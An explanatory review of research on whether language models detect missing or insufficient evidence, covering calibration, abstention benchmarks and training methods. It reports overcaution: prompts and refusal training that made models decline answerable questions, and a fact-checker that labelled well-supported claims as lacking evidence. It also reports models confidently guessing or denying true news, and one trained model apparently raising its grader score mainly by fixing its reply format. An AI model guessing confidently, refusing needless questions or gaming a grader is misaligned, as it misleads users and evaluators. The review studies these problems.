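Forum AI, a startup, graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from experts in foreign affairs and geopolitics. Anthropic responded to the study by asking to see the underlying data. Forum AI markets itself as an independent evaluator, so it has an interest in the result, and human graders need to confirm its error rates. The reported figures don't separate answers that lacked recent information from answers that misused it.

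### What a test of a finished product can't reveal

All these studies tested the products people use, which is their main strength. But an outsider usually can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a skipped search, poor results or the model's failure to use good results. Each problem needs a different fix. A better rule for when to search would fix skipped searches, but it wouldn't help a model that fails to use good results.

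The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* points out that the products also change without notice. A test that takes ten weeks may therefore cover several versions of the same chatbot. The Stanford study adds that most of the claims it tested were not new and that chatbots could do worse on breaking news.

A confident tone also doesn't imply high answer confidence. ChatGPT might have worded its flat denial the same way whether the model assigned the denial a probability of 99 percent or only slightly more than half. Studies of tone therefore show what users see, but they can't show whether the model had a useful signal that its reply left out.

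### Would a model accept news it couldn't have learned?

A controlled experiment can remove the hidden search by giving every model the same text. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) did this with 3,629 questions about dated events. Half of the events happened between January 2020 and April 2024, before the models' cutoffs, and half between November 2024 and April 2026, after the cutoffs. Each question came with one of three short passages in the style of a news report. One supported the right answer, one supported a false answer, and one contained no answer.

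The basic prompt warned that the passage might be incomplete or wrong. It told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, give the answer it believed, and abstain if neither was enough. The table shows how often (in percent) each model adopted the false answer, and how often it abstained when the passage had no answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't available for the older questions.

| Model | Adopted false answer: before → after cutoff | Abstained with no answer in passage: before → after cutoff |
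|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 → 92.0 | 5.3 → 59.7 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 → 80.5 | 7.8 → 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 82.1 → 94.1 | 6.1 → 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 → 93.4 | 31.6 → 62.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 → 88.8 | 14.7 → 64.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – → 71.6 | – → 80.9 |

The last column comes closest to testing whether a model signals that the news is missing. The models abstained much more often on questions from after the cutoff, but they still answered too many of them. With no passage, GPT-5.1 could answer 78 percent of the older questions and only 5 percent of the newer ones. When it had a passage that didn't help, it still answered about 40 percent of the newer questions. GPT-4.1-Mini answered 73 percent of them, although it too could answer only about 5 percent without a passage.

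The high rates in the middle column are less serious than they look, because a model with no information about an event cannot recognize a plausible false report of it, and a chatbot that rejected every unfamiliar report would be useless for news. Claude gave the passage's answer 71.6 percent of the time, whether the passage was true or false. Four of the other five models gave the answer from a false passage more often than the answer from a true one.

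A better reply would accept the report but tell the user that it came from a single unnamed source. The experiment couldn't show whether the model would add this caveat, because every prompt required the model to output only the answer.

These results seem to conflict with the Maduro case, in which ChatGPT rejected true reports that users had shown it. One likely reason is that the model's training strongly linked Maduro to the presidency, and his capture by a foreign army would sound like a hoax to anyone who hadn't seen the news. Most FutureBench questions, by contrast, ask for a detail, such as a name or a date, for which the model has learned no earlier answer. The passages also look like plain news text, whereas the users supplied screenshots.

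Lai and Huang used single passages written by Gemini 3 Flash, with no named sources and no live search. Gemini also graded the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92 percent of a sample of 200 grades, but no human checked them. The models are all from 2025 or earlier.

### Which instructions help?

Telling a model to check a passage before relying on it can lead it to accept more false answers. Lai and Huang tested a prompt called Verify, which tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy but also to use it as the main basis for the answer. On events before the cutoff, GPT-5.1 adopted 75 percent of the false answers with this prompt, up from 43 percent with the basic prompt, and o4-mini adopted 87 percent, up from 34. In most of the new errors, the model had answered correctly with the basic prompt.

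The next table shows what Verify did on events after the cutoff, again in percent.

| Model | Adopted false answer: basic prompt → Verify | Right answer from true passage: basic prompt → Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6 → 60.9 | 71.6 → 56.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8 → 76.9 | 82.0 → 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4 → 89.0 | 82.7 → 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0 → 91.2 | 86.9 → 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 94.1 → 94.0 | 86.6 → 82.4 |
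| o4-mini | 80.5 → 94.2 | 86.2 → 83.7 |

Three models adopted clearly fewer false answers, but mostly because they declined to answer more often. Of the 247 false answers that Claude stopped giving, 243 became abstentions. Claude also declined to answer many questions for which the passage was true. In all six models, Verify prevented more right answers than false ones, and this imbalance would be greater in practice if most search results are accurate.

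A different prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge if the two conflicted. On events before the cutoff, all five models adopted fewer false answers with this prompt, and their accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point. On questions that GPT-5.1 could answer without a passage, its rate of false answers fell from 33 percent under the basic prompt to 13 percent. Under Verify, it had swapped a right answer for the false one on 552 questions, and with this prompt it answered 546 of them correctly.

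Models have much less knowledge of their own to trust about events after their cutoff. Lai and Huang tested this prompt on newer events with only one model, o4-mini, and 902 questions. The model adopted 75 percent of the false answers, compared with 82 percent under the basic prompt, but its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points.

The prompt could do more harm when facts have changed. It describes a passage that contradicts the model's knowledge as "likely wrong". This is good advice for an event from 2021, but it could lead the model to reject a correct report that a president lost power this morning. A developer could limit the instruction to events before the cutoff, but the model would then need to know which events those are.

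## Is asking whether the evidence suffices more reliable than answer confidence?

When a question comes with documents, a developer can treat low confidence in the model's answer as a warning that information is missing, or ask the model directly whether the documents are enough to answer the question. Asking directly has worked fairly well in several experiments, but very few of them compared it with answer confidence.

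### Sufficient context and correct answers

Much of the later work builds on *Sufficient Context* (2024), by Hailey Joren and colleagues. They show a model a question with the retrieved documents and ask whether the documents are sufficient to infer the answer. The resulting label describes the question and the documents, so it doesn't depend on which model will answer or what it memorized in training. Separately, a grader marks each reply as correct, an abstention or a hallucination, which here means any wrong answer.

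The two labels often differ. Li and colleagues report that Joren and colleagues showed that models often answer correctly from insufficient context. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Joren and colleagues also found that small models abstain or make mistakes even when the context is sufficient, while large models tend to answer when it is insufficient.

An invented example shows why a developer might combine sufficiency with confidence. Suppose the documents are sufficient for 60 of 100 questions, and the model answers 54 of those correctly. On the other 40, it answers 16 correctly from memory and gets 24 wrong. Its confidence is high on 12 of those 16 correct answers and on only 3 of the 24 wrong ones.

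| Rule | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 |
| Answer only when the documents are sufficient | 54 | 6 |
| Also answer when they are insufficient but confidence is high | 66 | 9 |

Adding confidence produces 12 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones. Someone who only wants the right answer would probably accept that, but a lawyer who needs every answer to rest on the documents would not, because the documents don't support those 12 answers.

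Any such rule also needs accurate labels for whether the evidence is sufficient. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 11 datasets using the sufficiency prompt from *Sufficient Context*, and the model's accuracy ranged from 59 to 88 percent.

### Asking what is missing

Jain and Garimella argue that asking a model whether a passage is sufficient, yes or no, works for missing facts but often fails when the answer requires an inference. In one of their examples, a passage describes a scheme that lets local authorities keep part of the business rates they collect. The model called the passage insufficient for answering a question about the scheme's purpose because it failed to infer the purpose from what the scheme does.

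Their alternative, which they call identify-then-verify, has the model name the gap and then checks whether the gap is real:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, states what information is missing. It does this five times, with some randomness.
2. A program measures how similar the five statements are in meaning and picks the one closest to the rest. If they differ too much, the system can default to "insufficient".
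3. GPT-4o looks for the supposedly missing information in the documents. If it finds the information, the verdict is "sufficient", and otherwise it is "insufficient".

The judgment is repeated because single attempts are unstable. For example, one passage said that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to a tour, and the question was how much the band earned from the tour. One attempt rated the passage sufficient. Another rated it insufficient because the figure covered all the band's earnings, which is a reasonable point, although the dataset labels the passage "sufficient".

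The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on seven of the datasets, for the method and for GPT-4o's reply to the plain sufficiency question.

| Dataset | Plain question | Identify, then verify |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining two passages) | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (combining two or more facts) | 87.8 | 89.3 |
| MuSiQue-Full (two to four steps) | 59.5 | 72.1 |
| BBC (questions about news) | 63.9 | 78.8 |
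| Yelp (questions about reviews) | 61.8 | 68.5 |
| SQuAD v2 (short factual answers) | 82.9 | 69.5 |
| FaithEval (a key sentence removed or changed) | 78.1 | 57.6 |

Identify-then-verify did better than the plain question on nine of the 11 datasets, with the largest gains on questions that need inference or several steps. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because identify-then-verify uses six model calls and the plain question uses one. Asking the plain question five times and taking the majority verdict might close some of the gap.

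The checker did much worse on SQuAD v2 and FaithEval, where it accepted inferences that the datasets don't allow. For example, one FaithEval passage no longer contained the sentence saying that teachers are at high risk of burnout. The checker still rated the passage sufficient for a question about what teachers are at risk of, because it listed occupational stress as a hazard. When Jain and Garimella instructed the checker to require an explicit match, accuracy rose to 84 percent on SQuAD v2 and 90 percent on FaithEval.

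The FaithEval result is weaker than it looks because the researchers used only the part of FaithEval in which the passage lacks the answer. A system that always replied "insufficient" would score 100 percent, and a stricter checker, which gives that verdict more often, would score higher even if its judgement were no better. The paper gives no results for the strict version on the nine datasets where the lenient one had won.

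The method also describes what information is missing, and a search system can use that description as its next query. The study didn't measure answer confidence, so it can only show that one way of asking about sufficiency often works better than another. The researchers also removed questions that GPT-4o could answer without documents, where sufficiency and correctness are most likely to differ.

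### Predicting success from the evidence

Li and colleagues measure how sufficient the evidence is by a model's success rate instead of a yes-or-no label. Their method, SuffiCE, trains a model to predict this rate before it answers.

They first make several versions of each question, called evidence states, which differ only in the evidence shown. For medical cases, every state includes the patient's history, and some add the physical examination, scans or other tests. For MuSiQue, where each question needs three linked facts, a state shows some, all or none of the supporting paragraphs. Irrelevant paragraphs fill the remaining places, so the model can't judge sufficiency by counting paragraphs.

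The model then answers ten times from each state, and the share of correct answers is the success rate $\hat p$. In a separate prompt, the model must choose between A, to answer now, and S, to seek more information. The confidence score is the probability of A as a share of the two:

$$c = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{S})}$$

Training adjusts the model to reduce the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\hat p \log c - (1-\hat p)\log(1-c)$$

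If the model answers correctly in four of ten attempts, the loss is lowest at *c* = 0.4. The model therefore learns to give intermediate values when the evidence is only partly sufficient, instead of a confident yes or no.

One case concerns a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder. An X-ray suggests an obstruction, but only a biopsy confirms the cause. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

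| Evidence shown | Success rate | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and physical examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Before training, the model would have answered in every state. After training, a threshold of 0.9 would make it wait for the biopsy, although it was still overconfident when it had only the history.

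The case also gives an example of the two parts of the squared error mentioned earlier. For a question with *m* evidence states, let $\bar c$ and $\bar p$ be the average score and average success rate. Let $\delta_{st}$ be the change in the score from state *s* to state *t*, minus the change in the success rate. Then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_s (c_s - p_s)^2 = (\bar c - \bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{s,t}\delta_{st}^2$$

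The first term measures whether the score is right on average for this question, and the second measures whether it follows the evidence. In the boy's case, the untrained model's error is 0.151 + 0.104 = 0.255. Lowering all its scores equally could remove the 0.151 but would leave the 0.104. After training, the error is 0.007 + 0.015 = 0.022.

### How much did training help?

Li and colleagues tested Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and three Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. MIMIC contains real emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases, and MedQA contains cases based on American medical licensing questions. The Brier scores compare the model's score with its success rate rather than with whether a single answer was right. "Rescaled" means the researchers adjusted the untrained scores to fit the success rates in the training data without changing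 the order of the scores.

| Model and dataset | Brier: untrained | Brier: rescaled | Brier: trained | AUROC: untrained | AUROC: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, MIMIC | 0.219 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.686 | 0.844 |
| Kimi K2.6, MedQA | 0.223 | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
| Kimi K2.6, MuSiQue | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.134 | 0.750 | 0.787 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MIMIC | 0.127 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.788 | 0.857 |
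| Qwen3.8-27B, MedQA | 0.143 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.744 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MuSiQue | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.738 | 0.830 |

Kimi's Brier score on MIMIC fell by 0.114, but simple rescaling accounts for 0.095 of that. Before training, its probability estimates were far too low. Kimi was right 82 percent of the time on average, and a constant estimate of 0.82 would have had a Brier score of at most 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148, well below the 0.219 it had before training. The rise in AUROC from 0.686 to 0.844 is better evidence that training improved the model's judgement, because rescaling can't change the order of the estimates.

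Training also taught the models to respond to the right evidence. One MuSiQue question asks whom the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia appointed as arbitrator. The first paragraph identifies the religion as Islam and the second identifies the convert as Ali, but only the third names the arbitrator. When shown only the first two paragraphs for questions of this type, the model answered correctly 6 percent of the time. Its average score was 0.71 before training and 0.16 after. Before training, the score apparently rose with each relevant paragraph, even when the model still couldn't answer.

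Complete evidence didn't guarantee a correct answer either. For a question about when the Dutch reached New Zealand, Qwen3.5-9B was given all three supporting paragraphs but answered correctly in only three of ten attempts. Its score fell from 0.96 before training to 0.34 after. A perfect yes-or-no judge of the documents would have correctly labeled them "sufficient", but that label would have been a poor guide to whether this model would answer correctly.

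The trained scores didn't transfer well to other tasks. Training Qwen3.5-9B on MedQA raised its AUROC on MIMIC from 0.689 to 0.746 but worsened its Brier score from 0.124 to 0.167. The model had learned a typical success rate from the harder dataset, so its scores were too low on the easier one. The test sets are also small, with 60 to 80 patients or questions each.

A model may not need special access to itself to make these predictions. After training on Kimi's record of right and wrong answers, Qwen3.8-27B predicted Kimi's success at least as accurately, by Brier score, as Kimi did after the same training. The training therefore seems to teach a model which evidence makes a question answerable for a given model, and another model that is large enough can learn this too.

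### Few studies compare the two signals directly

SuffiCE beat every method in its main comparison, but none of those methods measures confidence in a finished answer. The untrained and rescaled scores come from the same answer-or-seek prompt. The third method asks the model to state, also before it answers, the probability that it could answer correctly. Li and colleagues discuss methods that score a finished answer but compare only those methods' features, not their results.

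In the untrained results for Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, the answer-or-seek probability had a higher AUROC than the stated probability in six of nine comparisons, a lower one in two and an equal one in the other. But the answer-or-seek probability is a token probability and the stated probability is a written number, so the difference may have nothing to do with asking whether the evidence suffices.

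Zhang and colleagues come closer to a direct test with their guessing games. They tested whether confidence matched accuracy at each turn and rose as clues accumulated. Widely used confidence methods did poorly on both. The researchers' sufficiency judgement, P(SUFFICIENT), did better, though they describe the task as far from solved.

Requiring confidence to rise with each clue is reasonable in a game where each clue rules out more cities, but it can be a bad requirement elsewhere. For the question about the arbitrator, the untrained score rose with each supporting paragraph while the chance of a right answer stayed near zero. P(SUFFICIENT) is also measured after the model answers, so any advantage it has comes from the content of the question, not its timing.

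Nazzal's study of fictional dementia cases also directly compared a model's confidence figure with its yes-or-no answers about needing more information. The yes-or-no answers were a clearer warning, but the study tested only one small model on one narrow choice between two diagnoses.

### Confidence before and after solving a problem

A sufficiency check before answering can save the computation needed to produce an answer. But the attempt may also provide useful evidence, such as a calculation that doesn't work out. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions, 500 maths problems and 400 logic puzzles. Each model estimated its chance of success, attempted the problem, and then estimated the probability that its answer was right.

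| Model and subject | Calibration error: before → after | AUROC: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.567 → 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

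Models' confidence after solving a problem distinguished right from wrong answers better than their confidence beforehand in five of the six comparisons, but most of the differences are within the margin of error. The one clear difference is for Claude on maths, where confidence beforehand was no better than guessing. On logic puzzles, solving the problem made GPT-5.4's confidence much better calibrated and Claude's much worse.

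This experiment limited replies to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer solutions. If so, the model would sometimes have judged an unfinished answer, and its confidence would have fallen for a reason that wouldn't arise in normal use.

Kale also tested the models on 201 questions about local news they were unlikely to know well, written by three native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language. Answering reduced GPT-5.4's overconfidence but didn't make it much better at recognizing which answers were wrong. Its calibration error fell from 0.421 before answering to 0.287 after, while its AUROC rose only from 0.521 to 0.579.

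None of these questions came with documents, so the study doesn't test sufficiency judgements. It suggests, however, that confidence reported after answering is often a stronger baseline than the pre-answer estimates Li and colleagues used. Comparing only against pre-answer estimates may therefore overstate the benefit of asking about sufficiency. If the system has to answer anyway, asking for confidence afterwards takes only one more short query.

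### Gaps that leave no visible trace

Researchers often make evidence insufficient by deleting part of it, and a model may detect the deletion without assessing whether the rest is enough. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ClueProbe, which has 1,721 questions about 598 short video clips. Some clips show the answer. Others show only a clue, or nothing relevant, because the camera missed the object or the event happened before or after the recording.

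The researchers asked each question with a plain prompt and again with a prompt that offered three options: answer, make a hedged guess or decline. In some tests they replaced the clip with a blank or unrelated one. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of five models, out of the ten tested, declined with the plain prompt and then with the three options. The blank and unrelated clips were paired with 200 questions that were answerable from the original clip. The last column covers 100 other questions that were not answerable from the original clip.

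| Model | Blank clip | Unrelated clip | Real clip without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 73 → 100 | 59 → 96 | 40 → 72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43 → 98 | 67 → 95 | 27 → 81 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3 → 100 | 20 → 96 | 12 → 81 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 0 → 85 | 0 → 89 | 3 → 85 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0 → 55 | 1 → 31 | 5 → 36 |

The two commercial models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, detected the problem much more often when a clip was obviously wrong than when an ordinary clip lacked the answer. An option to decline helped every model, but the difference remained for these two. A test that uses blank inputs would therefore overestimate how well they detect missing information in ordinary clips.

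Removing the video altogether had the opposite effect with the plain prompt. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 48 percent of the unanswerable questions when it had a video and only 5 percent when it had none. Inspecting a scene that lacked the answer seems to have prompted it to decline more often than having no evidence did.

The researchers conclude that models decline to answer when the picture shows signs of missing evidence, such as a blurred label. The open models' results mostly fit this. InternVL3.5-8B declined 56 percent of questions about things too small or blurred to identify, but only 14 percent of those about events outside the recording, which leave no trace in the picture. The two commercial models did the reverse, so the explanation doesn't cover the strongest models. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, declined 65 percent of the questions about small or blurred things and 85 percent of those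 about events outside the recording.

The models also had trouble with partial evidence. In one clip, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to a finished section, which suggests the next step but does not show it. Qwen3-VL-8B stated the next step as a fact under the plain prompt and declined to answer when it had three options. It made a suitable hedged guess on fewer than 2 percent of questions with partial evidence, while GPT-6.1 Terra did so on half of them.

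Training Qwen3-VL-8B on 147 examples of hedged guesses raised its rate of hedged guessing to 40 percent and barely changed how often it refused unanswerable questions. Training it to refuse on the same 147 questions instead made it decline 92 percent of questions with partial evidence and 16 percent of questions the video answered. This training taught the model to treat all incomplete evidence as insufficient, so it discarded useful clues.

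ClueProbe records the kind of reply a model gives but not its confidence, so it can't show whether confidence would have been a better signal of missing information. Its main lesson for text is that a fair test needs documents that discuss the subject but omit the answer.

### Fact-checkers and related but insufficient evidence

Fact-checking systems must decide whether they have enough evidence, because they label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* traced claims from two Wikipedia-based datasets, FEVER and FEVER 2.0, through one such system, in which Qwen3.5-9B judged each claim from up to eight retrieved passages. The researchers ran the system both with a collection of about 50 relevant passages for each dataset and with all of Wikipedia. The table shows how many claims it labelled correctly.

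| Claims | Small collection | All of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported or refuted | 57 of 66 | 56 of 66 |
| FEVER, not enough information | 24 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted | 44 of 62 | 45 of 62 |
| FEVER 2.0, not enough information | 25 of 31 | 8 of 31 |

Nearly all the additional errors were on claims without enough evidence. With all of Wikipedia available, the system made 51 errors on these claims: 48 were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted", and three were technical failures. The results with the small collection suggest that passages about related claims led the system to give these verdicts. The collection held nothing on the subject for 39 of the 65 claims, and the system got only one of those wrong. For the other 26, it held passages about a related claim, and the system got 15 wrong.

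The model therefore did well when every passage was irrelevant and badly when the passages were relevant but incomplete. The commercial models showed a similar pattern with real and unrelated video clips. Some of the responses counted as errors may be correct, since Wikipedia could contain evidence that the original annotators didn't find. According to the study, no system in a recent competition on real-world claims scored above 0.1 on the classes for insufficient and conflicting evidence.

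The researchers also tested an explicit sufficiency check. After each search, the model judged whether the passages were enough and, if not, named the missing fact and searched again, up to three rounds in all. When the system searched all of Wikipedia, adding the check took accuracy from 62 to 65 percent on FEVER and from 57 to 56 percent on FEVER 2.0. Rerunning the system without the check changed accuracy by 4 and 5 points, so neither result shows a real effect. The check more than doubled the number of model calls. It was used only to decide whether to search again, so the results don't show whether a judgment of "insufficient" would have been a good reason to decline to answer.

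The system was also too cautious. With the small collections, it labelled 34 supported or refuted claims as lacking information, including some from a third dataset of real-world claims. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model itself abstained. For example, it wouldn't conclude that a film described as science fiction was not a horror film, and that refusal is defensible. In the other 18, automatic rules replaced the model's verdict, often because its reply was formally inconsistent. A "not enough information" label from such a system therefore doesn't always mean that evidence is missing.

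### Choosing a signal for a decision

A sufficiency judgement is in principle better than answer confidence for deciding whether documents support an answer, because a model that remembers the fact can be justifiably confident even when the documents don't support it. The small direct comparisons also favour the sufficiency judgement. Nobody has shown that it beats confidence measured after answering for deciding whether a finished answer is correct, and a model can still misread complete documents. SuffiCE has the best results for deciding whether to search before answering, but it was trained on the task and compared only with other estimates made before answering.

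A system that needs both correct and supported answers needs both signals, since each combination calls for a different response.

| | High answer confidence | Low answer confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Documents judged sufficient | Answer and cite the passage | Have a person or a stronger model read the same documents |
| Documents judged insufficient | Search for support, or say that the answer comes from memory | Search again, ask the user or decline |

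A single score wouldn't show whether low confidence called for a better reader or more documents. The table also depends on both signals being accurate, which a developer would have to check on their own task. That check should include documents that are relevant but incomplete, because the commercial video models and the fact-checker did much better when the evidence was clearly irrelevant.

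## Why do models answer anyway, and can training change it?

A model that answers an unanswerable question may not have recognized that information is missing, or it may have learned to answer anyway. Several earlier results suggest the second explanation. A system prompt made models abstain more often in AbstentionBench, and probes found signs of unanswerability that the models' replies left out. Researchers mostly attribute the tendency to answer anyway to the training text, the tests developers use to compare models, and the rewards in later training. Some retraining attempts have sharply reduced confident errors, but most of these attempts used only answerable questions.

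### What a model learns from ordinary text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that such errors would arise even if the training text contained no false statements. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to imitate how often different statements occur. People often state birthdays, so a model that imitates the text well states them too, including for people whose birthdays it never saw. No pattern in the text reveals the right date, so nearly all of its dates for those people are wrong.

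To estimate how common these errors are, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others. Leaving out some small correction terms, their result is

$$\text{error rate} \gtrsim \frac{\text{facts that appear exactly once}}{\text{training examples}}$$

If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the model's probabilities match the text reasonably well. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the text very poorly. Because a model can avoid errors by declining to answer, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable.

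A related explanation is that training examples nearly always pair a question with an answer. The evidence for this is indirect, because developers don't publish how often their own examples end in "I don't know". Research datasets often do follow this pattern. In HotpotQA, for example, all 90,447 training questions have answers. When abstention fell during Tülu 3's training, Kirichenko and colleagues suspected a shortage of examples with missing context, but they didn't test the idea. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on invented concepts and reports that they treat these much like real but rare ones, which would be expected if unfamiliar names in the training text almost always refer to something real.

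### Tests that give no credit for declining

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing therefore never lowers a model's score, and a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right adds 0.2 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has a positive expected score only above the threshold:

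$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

With a threshold of 50 percent, the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, so a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The table gives expected scores for other cases. "I don't know" scores zero in every column.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
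|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its formula gives 3. AA-Omniscience's net score already works like the column with a penalty of 1.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts. This count shows that the incentive exists but doesn't establish that it causes models to guess. The paper has no experiment that trains the same model under each grading rule and compares the results. It reprints an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and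 less so after reinforcement learning, but that stage changed much more than the model's willingness to guess. In May 2026, *Nature* published a version of the paper under a title that attributes hallucinations to grading, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

The argument applies most directly to hard questions that have answers. If a question has no right answer, a guess and "I don't know" both score zero, so the test gives no reason to guess. Grading can explain guesses on unanswerable questions only if the model can't tell them from hard ones, or if a habit of guessing learned on hard questions carries over. Kalai and colleagues also leave out some ambiguous questions, such as one about "phones" from a user who means landlines.

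### Rewards that depend only on the final answer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, that grading rule becomes part of the training.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It guesses in eight of ten attempts at a question, with a 20 percent chance of being right each time, and says "I don't know" in the other two. The average reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Common training methods reinforce attempts that score above the average for the same question. A guess scores 0.2 on average, which is above 0.16, while "I don't know" scores 0 and becomes rarer. On a question with no right answer, every attempt scores 0 and nothing is reinforced, so any change in how the model treats such questions must come from training on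 answerable ones.

Models in AbstentionBench abstained less after reasoning training, which fits this account. But the models compared also differed in their training data, so a test of the account would have to change only the reward.

People's ratings might have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their preferences learn to sound sure. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and Tülu 3 is a partial counterexample, since preference training made it abstain more often on most kinds of question.

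### Training a model to state or mark its doubts

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, tried two rewards that take uncertainty into account. With the first, the model answers a factual question and then states a probability *p* that its answer is right. It earns $2p - p^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is

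$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2qp - p^2$$

The expected reward is largest when *p* = *q*. A model with a 20 percent chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.04 if it states 20 percent confidence and −0.45 if it states 90 percent. The reward encourages accurate confidence, but it doesn't teach the model to decline, because a guess with accurately stated low confidence never has a negative expected reward.

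The table compares this training with other methods on five sets of factual questions. Rescaling adjusts the untrained model's confidence for each question, and imitation trains the model to copy target confidence figures.

| Method | Exact answers | Calibration error | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| P(True) | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
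| Rescaling | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Imitation | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| New reward | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

With accuracy this low, a model that stated 27 percent confidence every time could match the last two columns without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The trained model did better than that in another evaluation, judging by its Brier score. It got 35.8 percent of answers right, so stating the same confidence every time would have given a score of 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.230 at best, and the model scored 0.166.

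With the second reward, the model writes an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning when it doubts a fact. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer loses 2 points without the marker and earns nothing with it. The marker pays off when

$$3.5q > 5q - 2(1-q) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < 0.57$$

Training reduced the share of wrong answers that were unmarked factual errors from 48.5 to 4.3 percent. On a set of development questions, the marker and a small probe together flagged 576 of 653 wrong answers. The result was weaker across six datasets, where the marker alone appeared with 59 percent of wrong answers, up from 38 percent.

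Guo and colleagues also report that accuracy on those six datasets rose from 17.7 to 28.5 percent. But the grader reads the final answer line, and the share of replies with one rose from 58.9 to 99.9 percent. Among those replies, accuracy was about 30 percent before training and 29 percent after. The model seems to have learned to finish its replies in the required format rather than to answer more accurately.

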